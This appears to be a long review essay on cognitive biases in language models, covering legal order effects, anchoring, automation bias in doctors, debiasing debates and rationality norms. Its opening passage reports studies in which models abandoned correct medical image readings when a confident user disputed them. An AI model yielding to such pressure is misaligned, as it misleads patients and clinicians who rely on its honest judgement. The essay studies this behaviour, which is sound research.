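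Some models abandon correct answers when a user disagrees. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reviews a test in which a confident user disputed what a medical image showed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59 percent. Some models built specially for medicine did so in over 95 percent, though this was partly because they failed to follow instructions. Models gave in most often to users who presented themselves as senior physicians.

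### Whether users pass on their own biases

Patients and clients often reason badly without insisting on a particular answer. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested whether this makes a model reason badly too. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, decisions from Malberg and colleagues' collection, covering nine biases. Each decision came either with no earlier message, after a neutral message from a user, or after a message that showed one of the nine biases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the bias was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. The effects are then

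any message: 0.436 − 0.350 = +0.086

bias in the message: 0.401 − 0.436 = −0.035

total: 0.401 − 0.350 = +0.051

Having any conversation made this model more biased, and the user's bias slightly reduced that effect. Without the neutral message for comparison, the researchers would have concluded that the user's bias caused the increase. Biased messages raised the total in six of the eight models, left GPT-4o's unchanged, and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

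Users did not pass on their particular bias to the models either. A message that showed anchoring, for instance, was no more likely to produce anchoring than a message that showed some other bias. Only the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, rose in all eight models, and it rose whichever bias the user showed.

The scores leave out the direction of each shift, as in Malberg and colleagues' ranking, so erratic answers count as bias. Llama's score could therefore have risen from 0.350 to 0.436 because a longer conversation made its answers more erratic, not because it reasoned more like a biased person.

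Patients who have already settled on a diagnosis are probably a greater danger. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated a patient who held to a wrong diagnosis throughout the consultation. The study treats this as a stress test that may overstate the usual risk, since many real patients only emphasise some symptoms or leave others out.

### The order of evidence in criminal cases

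Legal advice raises a similar problem when a model reads evidence for and against someone. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the conclusion. If the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, and the incriminating evidence multiplies them by 6 and the exonerating evidence by ⅓, they end at 2 to 1 whichever the model reads first.

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this with six real Polish criminal cases in simplified form. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Half the evidence suggested guilt and half suggested innocence, and the researchers varied which half came first. In some runs, the model also had to give a verdict after the first half. Each model made 720 final judgements. The comparison was with 715 judgements that 120 people, including judges, prosecutors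 and defence attorneys, had made in an earlier study. The average final ratings were:

| Evidence that came last | Verdicts | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exonerating | Final only | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Exonerating | Halfway and final | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Incriminating | Final only | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| Incriminating | Halfway and final | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to the evidence that came last. Averaged over the two procedures, putting the incriminating evidence last raised the rating by 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The mix of cases varied slightly between conditions, so small differences in the table may not mean much. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from ordinary writing, where later statements often update earlier ones. Giving more weight to later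 information would be sensible when a second laboratory report corrects the first, but here neither half of the evidence replaced the other.

The halfway verdict affected the models differently from people. In people, it strengthened the effect of the later evidence, lowering the final rating when that evidence was exonerating and raising it when it was incriminating. The verdict raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, an error unlike the human one. It raised GPT-5.2's rating only when the incriminating evidence came last.

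Bessis and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the model anchors on its own first answer. Anchoring could explain why GPT-4o's final rating rose when the incriminating evidence came first. But the final rating also rose, by 1.27 points, when the exonerating evidence came first. In that case the halfway rating was presumably low, so anchoring on it should have lowered the final rating. The researchers propose asking an unrelated question halfway through, which would show whether the verdict itself matters or any interruption has the same effect.

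They also tried three prompts meant to reduce the biases, telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its judgement. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, leaving most of it in place. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its judgement raised its order effect by 0.39 points, nearly doubling it. But the models could reply only with a number, so they never wrote the justification. The results may not apply to a model that explains its reasoning before reaching a verdict.

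GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to order than the people in the study, many of whom were legal professionals. The study didn't score the ratings against a correct verdict, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 judged the cases better.

### Jev and the dice

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* also includes a legal task. Jev, the decision model that always failed an edited version of the Linda problem, read about a shoplifting case and chose a sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. Before the case, the prompt gave the sum of two dice. Raising the sum from 3 to 9 increased the average sentence by 0.30 months, or about nine days. In the experiment on legal professionals that inspired the test, the same change added 2.53 months. The anchoring indexes are

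Jev: 0.302 ÷ (9 − 3) ≈ 0.05

people: 2.53 ÷ (9 − 3) ≈ 0.42

Any effect of dice on a criminal sentence is an error, but the effect on Jev's sentences was about an eighth as large as the effect on people's. The comparison is rough because the researchers calculated Jev's sentences from the probabilities it gave to each point on the scale, and Jev's developer warns against treating such scores as exact values.

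The order of the options mattered more on another task, in which Jev chose between a programme that eliminated one risk completely and one that prevented more harm overall. Jev picked the one that prevented more harm 99.6 percent of the time with one order and 65.6 percent with the other.

Software that uses Jev may act on its probabilities, so a bias can matter even when the chosen answer stays the same. In the original disease problem, Jev nearly always chose the programme with the guaranteed outcome, but describing the outcomes as deaths raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 points. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* gives the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80 percent and otherwise passes it to a person. A shift from 83 to 77 percent would send the request to a person instead.

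Jev's failure on the edited Linda problem extended to other conjunction problems. Across thirty more, 54 percent of its 15,000 responses were wrong. It got eleven of the problems right every time and nine wrong every time, so a test with only one or two of them could give it a score of 100 percent or zero.

### How people respond to wrong advice

A bad recommendation does less harm if the user notices the mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For one group, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Even these trained doctors showed automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's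 output.

In an earlier study of nine cases of acute respiratory failure, ordinary AI predictions made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate, but systematically biased predictions made them less accurate, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

Advice can also change whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline any question. The researchers chose questions that their model almost always got wrong.

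In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. When the experiment was repeated with prewritten wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, access to the model cut correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. People must therefore have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as answering questions they would otherwise have declined. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with access to the model.

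Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. In the first of these experiments, paid participants without the model got 33 percent right and declined 21 percent, which leaves 46 percent wrong. Those with the model got 17 percent right and declined 2 percent, which leaves 81 percent wrong. The average results per question were

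without the model: 10 × (0.33 − 0.46) = −1.3 cents

with the model: 10 × (0.17 − 0.81) = −6.4 cents

Paying people made them consult the model slightly less and answer more accurately when they had it. But even when reminded of the payment before every question, people with the model declined to answer only 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent without it. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results.

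Following the advice may have been reasonable. People who had found chatbots reliable had little reason to suspect that these questions were unusually hard for a model. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't test advice that was usually right, and if a model were right 95 percent of the time, declining less often would be sensible. The experiments show that people can't be relied on to notice when a confident answer is wrong, though a few cents per question may not motivate people to take as much care as they would over a diagnosis.

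### Biased advisers that outperform doctors

A measurable bias doesn't make an adviser worse than the person it advises. For numerical estimates, the average squared error is

bias² + variance

Suppose the true chance of a disease is 40 percent. A model always says 45 percent, so its average squared error is 5², or 25. A group of doctors is unbiased, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their average squared error is 15², or 225. The doctors would do better on a test for bias, but a patient who can ask only one doctor would usually get a better estimate from the model.

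GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases Wang and Redelmeier tested for, but NEJM Clinician also describes a study in which it did better than 50 physicians on six difficult cases. Its median score was 92 percent, compared with 74 percent for physicians using their usual resources.

Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with two experienced doctors on 76 real emergency patients, using the text of their medical records. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses and could rarely tell which came from the model. These are the percentages of cases with an exact or very close diagnosis:

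| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

o1's lead over the two doctors was largest when patients arrived and there was the least information, even though it missed the diagnosis in a third of cases at that stage. This can be consistent with a study of 21 models on 29 cases, reported in Medical Economics. Those models reached the correct diagnosis over 90 percent of the time when given all the facts, but did poorly at the early, open-ended stage.

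Other comparisons show wider gaps. In another Medical Economics report, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 percent for 20 internists. Revell (October 2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of specialists was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the system also chose cheaper tests, though under simulated conditions.

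Models don't outperform people on every task. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested models on prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on matching questions, but on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below a chief physician. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their tests used only text, while doctors can see and hear the patient, and that emergency doctors often have to decide what to do next before they know the diagnosis. There is no similar evidence for the criminal cases, because nobody has compared the models' verdicts with a correct answer.

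Better advice also doesn't always lead to better decisions. On the six difficult cases, physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, only 2 points above those without it and 16 points below GPT-4 alone. They seem to have underused good advice, while Marcoccia and colleagues' participants relied too much on bad advice. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* therefore argues for testing whether a clinician does better with the model than without it, even if the model has biases. Such a test should include both right and wrong recommendations, because doctors who accept every recommendation need different help from those who ignore them all.

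## Which target for which use

Mirco Musolesi, who helped test seven models on twelve classic puzzles, asked in The Decoder's *Inconsistent and illogical* whether we want machines that make mistakes as people do or perfect ones. The answer depends on the use, and some uses need both kinds.

| Use | What counts as success | Errors that do harm | What the opposite target would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
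| Cognitive modelling | The same answers as people, in the same proportions, from a similar process | Mistakes people never make; good predictions from an unrelated process | A perfect reasoner can't show why people go wrong |
| Simulated participants | The averages, spread and correlations of real people's answers | Too little variation; too much coherence | Researchers would plan surveys and policies for people who don't exist |
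| Advice | Sound answers that serve the user's own goals | Any error that changes the recommendation, human-like or not | The adviser would repeat mistakes the user needs help to avoid |
| An assistant that anticipates its user's errors | A sound answer, plus a correct prediction of where the user will go wrong | Sharing the error, missing it or exploiting it | Copying the user would spoil the answer; assuming the user is rational would leave the mistake in place |

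Cognitive modelling and simulation both aim at human-likeness, but only the psychologist also needs the model to reach its answers as people do.

Assisting people is the hardest of these uses. For example, after a positive test for a rare disease, a patient may well ignore the base rate and overestimate the chance of having it. An assistant that predicts this mistake can start by explaining how many healthy people also test positive.

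An assistant also has to predict errors to work out what its user wants. Suppose a client won't sell a share that has fallen, and the assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that the client does or doesn't expect a recovery. Clients who expect one keep the share 90 percent of the time. If the assistant assumes that the others are rational and keep it only 10 percent of the time, it will put the chance that this client expects a recovery at

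0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

But many investors hold on to losing shares whatever they expect. If 60 percent of the others would keep this one, the right figure is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

An assistant that overrates its users' rationality will treat some of their errors as considered views. Aligned models seem prone to this. Liu and colleagues found that these models predict people will choose more rationally than they do, and Shapira and colleagues found that base models usually predict people's choices in repeated bargaining better than aligned models do. A developer could use one model to answer the user and another, trained on human choices, to predict what the user will choose.

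### The case for removing biases generally

Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, treat human-like biases as faults to find and remove in models that help with decisions. They tested models on student admissions and tried several remedies, including having a model rewrite the prompt without the detail that triggers the bias.

The best argument for this position is scale. Doctors' biases differ, so a second doctor may catch the first one's mistake. If millions of people consult one model, the same bias pushes them all in the same direction, and asking the model again won't help. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, add that models' biases are hard to see, exaggerate human ones, spread back to people and intensify from one generation of models to the next. The last claim fits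 some of the results on choices about money, but not those on questions of probability, where newer models did much better.

Deleting a biasing detail from the prompt has an advantage over warning the model to ignore it, because the model can't anchor on a roulette wheel number that isn't in the prompt. Jhang cites work by Christian and Mazor that makes this distinction. But someone has to decide what to delete, and deleting an expert's estimate or a seller's asking price would remove useful evidence.

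A remedy also has to work when nobody knows which bias to look for. Malberg and colleagues point out that Echterhoff and colleagues covered only five biases in a single setting. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) argues that earlier methods assume each prompt contains exactly one bias and do poorly when it may contain any number. The paper proposes revising the prompt repeatedly instead.

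Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, show how much it helps a model to know which bias to look for. They wrote 205 multiple-choice questions, each built around one of eight biases, and gave them to three models that are now old. GPT-4 got 33.2 percent right with an ordinary prompt, 68.3 percent when told to look for cognitive biases in general, and 79.0 percent when told which bias to look for. When it could also decline to answer, 93.5 percent of its answers were right, but judging from the reported error rates, it answered only about 60 percent of the questions.

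Every question contained a trap, and naming it gives away much of the answer. A fair test would include questions without a trap, to see whether the warning causes new mistakes. That might happen, since the warnings in *CogBias* lowered accuracy on judgement tasks. Zhong and colleagues argue against removing every bias because some shortcuts are useful. Their results don't support this, since accuracy rose when the models looked for biases and no test showed a bias helping.

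### Whether fewer biases mean better decisions

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi defend some cognitive biases. They accept the broad agreement that developers should reduce social stereotypes in models, but say that nobody has properly debated whether to do the same with cognitive biases. They question two assumptions made by researchers who remove these biases: that the biases do no good, and that a model without them is neutral.

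They argue that mental shortcuts often lead people to satisfactory answers. Even framing can be useful, because a physician may describe a treatment positively or negatively depending on how it compares with the alternatives, which helps guide the patient's decision. This is a good defence of a patient who trusts the physician's choice of words, but not of a model that recommends a treatment with 90 percent survival over one with 10 percent mortality when it can see both figures.

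They argue that an unbiased model isn't neutral, using the example of a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians and will hit one if it turns. A car biased towards inaction will keep going, but the developers of a car without that bias still had to decide that it should turn. People who hear that a model is free of bias may also think it is objective and trust it too much.

Dentella and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep the biases that work well in practice. But whether a bias works well depends on the situation and on which outcome people want. A developer who sells one model worldwide would be making that choice for users of different ages, cultures and circumstances. Researchers already make such choices when they define a bias. Weerasekara and colleagues, for example, count staying with the current option as biased when switching has a positive expected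 value, a definition that barely allows for a person's dislike of risk.

Their argument goes too far when they extend it to the yes–no bias, which is a mistake under any set of values. However, correcting the mistake requires a value judgement, because the developer has to decide which of the model's two contradictory answers to keep. Training the model to pick one at random and stick to it would make the model consistent without making its advice any better.

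So reducing biases can fail to improve decisions. The supposed bias may have been a reasonable preference, or it may have been real but less harmful than whatever replaced it.

### The older dispute about human rationality

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people since the 1980s. In 1996, Gerd Gigerenzer objected that Kahneman and Tversky's norms were too narrow because they left out things a sensible person would consider, such as what "probable" means in everyday speech. He also objected that their heuristics were so vague that they could explain almost any result after the fact.

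The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) gave the best-known defence of an apparent error, one that people make in Wason's card task. In one version, people see an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The logically correct choice is the ace and the seven, but most people choose the ace and the two.

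Oaksford and Chater assume that people want to find out whether aces and twos go together in general, and that both are fairly rare. Suppose that 10 percent of cards have an ace on one side, 20 percent have a two on the other, and the rule is as likely to be true as not. If it is false, aces and twos are unrelated. These are the chances of each discovery:

| Card turned | Discovery | If the rule is true | If the rule is false |
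|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | A two | 100% | 20% |
| Two | An ace | 50% | 10% |
| Seven | An ace | 0% | 10% |
| King | A two | 11% | 20% |

The seven probably has no ace behind it whether or not the rule is true, so turning it usually reveals little. Uncertainty about the rule starts at 1 bit of Shannon entropy. On average, turning the ace removes 0.61 bits, the two 0.15, the seven 0.05 and the king 0.01. The ace and the two, which people usually choose, are therefore the most informative pair.

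This is an impressive account of what people do, but it addresses a different question. Someone who has to check whether a rule holds for the four cards on the table still needs to turn over the card showing 7. People who turn over the card showing 2 instead may be using a habit that works well in other situations but not in this one.

Kahneman complained in 1981 that his critics recognised only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists." Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) compared the critics to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who insists that we live in the best of all possible worlds. They also found that students with higher college admission test scores gave the standard answers more often on many of the puzzles. If everyone were reasoning well by some other standard, it would be odd for the most able students to depart from it. A critic can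 reply that students who are good at tests are also good at guessing what a tester wants.

The same evidence would be weaker for models. More capable models give the standard answers about probability more often, but developers train them on textbooks and reward textbook answers. Their progress reflects what the training rewards, so it can't be used to judge whether the textbook norms are right.

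### Thorstad's cautious optimism

The philosopher David Thorstad uses arguments from Gigerenzer's side to defend models. *Cognitive bias in large language models* (Thorstad, 2024) examines three accusations of bias and defends what he calls cautious optimism, the view that the evidence for many alleged biases is weak, though some biases are real.

The first concerns Wason's cards. Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, made the logical choice no more than about half the time in any version of the task, and often turned the card that people wrongly turn. Thorstad replies that if Oaksford and Chater's account excuses people's choices, it should also excuse Chinchilla's. Chinchilla did much better on the logical version after a little training on it, which Thorstad takes as evidence that it could already reason logically but had understood the question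 differently. The training could equally have taught it a new skill. The defence also depends on the model making the informative choice reliably, but GPT-3 chose a different, uninformative pair when Binz and Schulz reordered the cards.

Thorstad's second case is stronger. Lin and Ng (2023) trained GPT-3 to classify descriptions of two drugs as one of four kinds of interaction or as "no interaction". They then replaced all the medical terms with "N/A" and said an unbiased model would choose each of the five categories 20 percent of the time. They counted any difference from 20 percent as availability bias, the tendency to judge something common because examples come easily to mind. But 85.2 percent of the examples in the full data set were "no interaction". A model with no other information should use that base rate, so Lin and Ng were treating correct Bayesian reasoning as a bias.

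After training on all 25,296 examples, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 72 percent of the time, so if anything it relied too little on the base rate. But the version trained on only 100 examples chose it about 98 percent of the time, which means it relied too much on the base rate, unless nearly all of those examples happened to be "no interaction".

In the last case, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) put a tempting but wrong solution before a programming problem, and two models often copied lines from it. Thorstad points out that the wrong solution resembled the right one, and that programmers rarely try to mislead a model, so it was reasonable to treat the code as relevant. To show a bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that the models relied on the code more than was justified. This is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but a programmer whose assistant copies bugs from elsewhere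 in a file has a problem whether or not the copying was rational.

A 2023 study by Talboy and Fuller found that models' choices in the disease problem changed with the wording. Thorstad accepts that this framing effect is real and undesirable, and he is right to, since the wording changes no fact about the disease. Many of the tests on which models do badly are of this kind, and Thorstad's cautious optimism about model biases doesn't apply to them.

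The full paper also borrows an argument from Dasgupta and colleagues. If people and language models, which work very differently, give the same strange answer, the answer may be a sensible response to the problem. This would be persuasive if the models had developed independently of people. But they learned from human writing and could easily have picked up the mistake there, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that the answer is sensible.

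### Whether human shortcuts make sense for a machine

Resource rationality is a middle position between calling people irrational and excusing every error. The standard is how good a way of thinking's answers are, weighed against the time and effort needed to produce them. A person with little time may be right to accept a rough answer.

Estimating the year of George Washington's first election is an example. Many people start from 1776, the year of American independence, and adjust upwards. According to Thorstad, a typical answer is 1786.5, while the correct one is 1789. Suppose that each round of thought closes half of the remaining gap, each year of error costs 1 unit and each round costs 2. After n rounds the total cost is

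13 × (½)ⁿ + 2n

This is 13 with no adjustment, 8.5 after one round, 7.25 after two and about 7.6 after three. The best policy is to stop after two rounds, which gives an answer of about 1785.8. That answer is biased towards the starting point, but more thought would not be worth the effort.

Now suppose the penalty for each round is only 0.01 units for a machine. It should continue for ten rounds, which leaves an error of about five days. The same principle no longer justifies the human answer. So human limits don't justify the same shortcut in a machine unless the machine has similar limits.

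Models have limits too. Written reasoning takes time and costs money, so a quick answer to a trivial question can be sensible. Jhang found that a short written calculation removed most of the error on problems that require Bayes' rule, which suggests that models answering directly were trading accuracy for speed. A user making a medical decision should want the calculation. In Kraishan's tests, however, extra thinking didn't reduce the bias, so saving time or money doesn't justify it.

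Other shortcuts exist because information is scarce, which a faster computer doesn't fix. Suppose a hospital has records of only ten patients with a rare disease. Counting every symptom equally may predict new cases better than estimating a separate weight for each one, because ten patients are too few to estimate the weights well. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton (2009) use this kind of case to argue that biased minds can make better inferences. The argument applies equally to a machine with only those ten records.

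Whether a machine needs a human reasoning shortcut depends on what the shortcut does. A machine may not need one that saves memory or mental effort, but it may need one that protects against drawing too much from too little evidence as much as a person does. A model simulating a human participant should take the shortcut whenever people do, regardless of its purpose.

### Whether norms of coherence apply to language models

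All these arguments assume that it makes sense to call a model irrational. A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because no norms of reasoning apply to it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that the same is true of base models, but that norms of reasoning do apply to many aligned models.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs aim at truth. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Training gives a base model a different aim, which is to predict text. If the text contains contradictions, a model that reproduces them is meeting that aim. Any representation of the world in a base model has to be useful for predicting text, but needn't be true. During alignment, human raters can then reward the model for truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues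 say that the model's internal states can then acquire truth as an aim and so become beliefs. Since the truth contains no contradictions, these beliefs ought to be coherent.

Some norms concern how strongly someone believes something, so Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure this in a model. They ask whether a statement is true, then compare the probability of the answers that agree with the probability of those that disagree:

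strength of belief = P(agree) ÷ (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Shapira and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" in the same way.

The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 why anyone who wants accurate beliefs should follow the rules of probability. Suppose a model assigns a degree of belief of 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, which breaks those rules because the two add up to more than 1. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of these beliefs by adding up the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

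| Belief in rain, belief in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The coherent beliefs are more accurate whatever the weather does. Joyce proved that some coherent set always beats an incoherent one in this way.

The proposed measure is unreliable for models that lean towards answering "no", because such a model may show a low strength of belief in both a statement and its opposite. Hofweber and colleagues would call this incoherent belief, but it may only be a preference for the word "no". They also say the measure won't work for a model that can lie.

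It is also hard to tell when an aligned model has broken the norm, because it first learned from contradictory text. An inconsistent answer could mean that the model failed to be coherent or that it accurately copied the text. In related work, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's internal probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, but existing methods for changing a model's beliefs fell far short of ideal Bayesian revision.

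Hofweber and colleagues don't think norms for updating beliefs apply to language models yet, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model that can't perceive the world. This argument is less convincing, because they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a model that reads a test result or a witness statement in a prompt seems to be in much the same position.

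On their account, a model trained only to match people's answers would not be irrational when it reproduced a fallacy, since it was not trained to give true answers. Whether the model is irrational matters less when people use it for advice. A doctor needs a thermometer to give the right temperature even though it has no beliefs. Similarly, a patient who gets two incompatible recommendations for the same operation has a problem even if the model that gave them is not irrational.

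### When accuracy and fairness conflict

Sometimes a model can't meet every norm at once. Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. If more doctors are men, probability theory implies the man is more likely to be the doctor. But many people would think it unfair to judge either of them by their sex.

Cao and colleagues (2019) found that people use such statistics themselves but condemn others for doing so. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before seeing any other evidence, GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at about 73 percent, and Claude at about 67. In the main test of hypocrisy, the models first answered similar questions about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read that a man and a woman had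 both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' own numbers weaken the charge. In almost every run, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. People tended to think that some nurses do perform surgery. Suppose that 60 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women at a hospital are doctors and the rest are nurses, and that 30 percent of doctors and 1 percent of nurses perform surgery. The chances that a person who has performed surgery is a doctor are then

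man: (0.6 × 0.30) ÷ (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.01) ≈ 98%

woman: (0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 88%

With these figures, Person X would be right. With the models' figure of zero, both chances are 100 percent. The models may still have been too harsh, since a small factual mistake doesn't make someone unjust or unintelligent.

A pilot experiment with other jobs is better evidence. Person X said that a man who carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who did the same, and made similar claims about firefighters and construction workers. Plenty of people who aren't butchers carve pigs, so the base rate should matter. People condemned these statements less than the one about doctors, and their ratings for the construction worker weren't reliably below neutral. Both models strongly condemned all of these statements. But the models didn't give their own probabilities, so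 the experiment can't show that they contradicted themselves. Asking them for both a probability and a judgment of Person X in the butcher case would be a much better test.

The right norm depends on the decision. A model that estimates breast cancer risk should use the fact that the disease is far more common in women, because leaving it out would harm patients. A model that helps choose between two surgeons for a job should look at their records and ignore how many surgeons are men, even if that statistic would slightly improve a guess about someone whose record was unknown. Requiring the models to be rational doesn't settle which facts they may use, because their probabilities could be perfectly coherent either way.

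A simulated participant has to reproduce the conflict as people experience it, which GPT-4o and Claude couldn't do. In a pilot experiment with 199 people, 93 percent said that the man and the woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and 7 percent chose the man. Both models' answer was "equally likely" every time. People's average ratings of Person X had a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Claude. A researcher who used Claude in place of people would conclude that everyone held the same extreme opinion.

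Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would be the harsher judge because Anthropic trains it on an explicit set of values. It was. In a game about sharing money, Claude typically gave Person X nothing, compared with 15 cents for someone who said "equally likely", while GPT-4o gave both about the same amount. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the written values caused the difference.

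### What developers say they want

Developers' published aims for their assistants are mostly close to the rationality target. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, so that its confidence matches how likely it is to be right. For example, about 70 percent of the statements a calibrated model makes with 70 percent confidence are true. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid motivated reasoning and to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones.

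OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty when it matters. The 2025 version ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also says that the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. This is close to the norm of invariance, which many models break in framing tests.

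Both documents describe aims, and a model can fall well short of them. They also allow for the human-likeness target. Anthropic's rules on honesty cover what Claude sincerely asserts, not what it says when a user asks it to play a part. Claude can therefore answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem when it is standing in for a survey respondent, but should say 5 cents when someone wants the correct answer.

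The constitution's rule against influencing people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses is the most relevant one for an assistant that predicts its user's mistakes. A model that can predict that a high opening price will raise a buyer's offer could warn the buyer or help the seller exploit the effect. Both uses require the same accurate prediction of human error, so neither a test of rationality nor a test of human-likeness would distinguish them.
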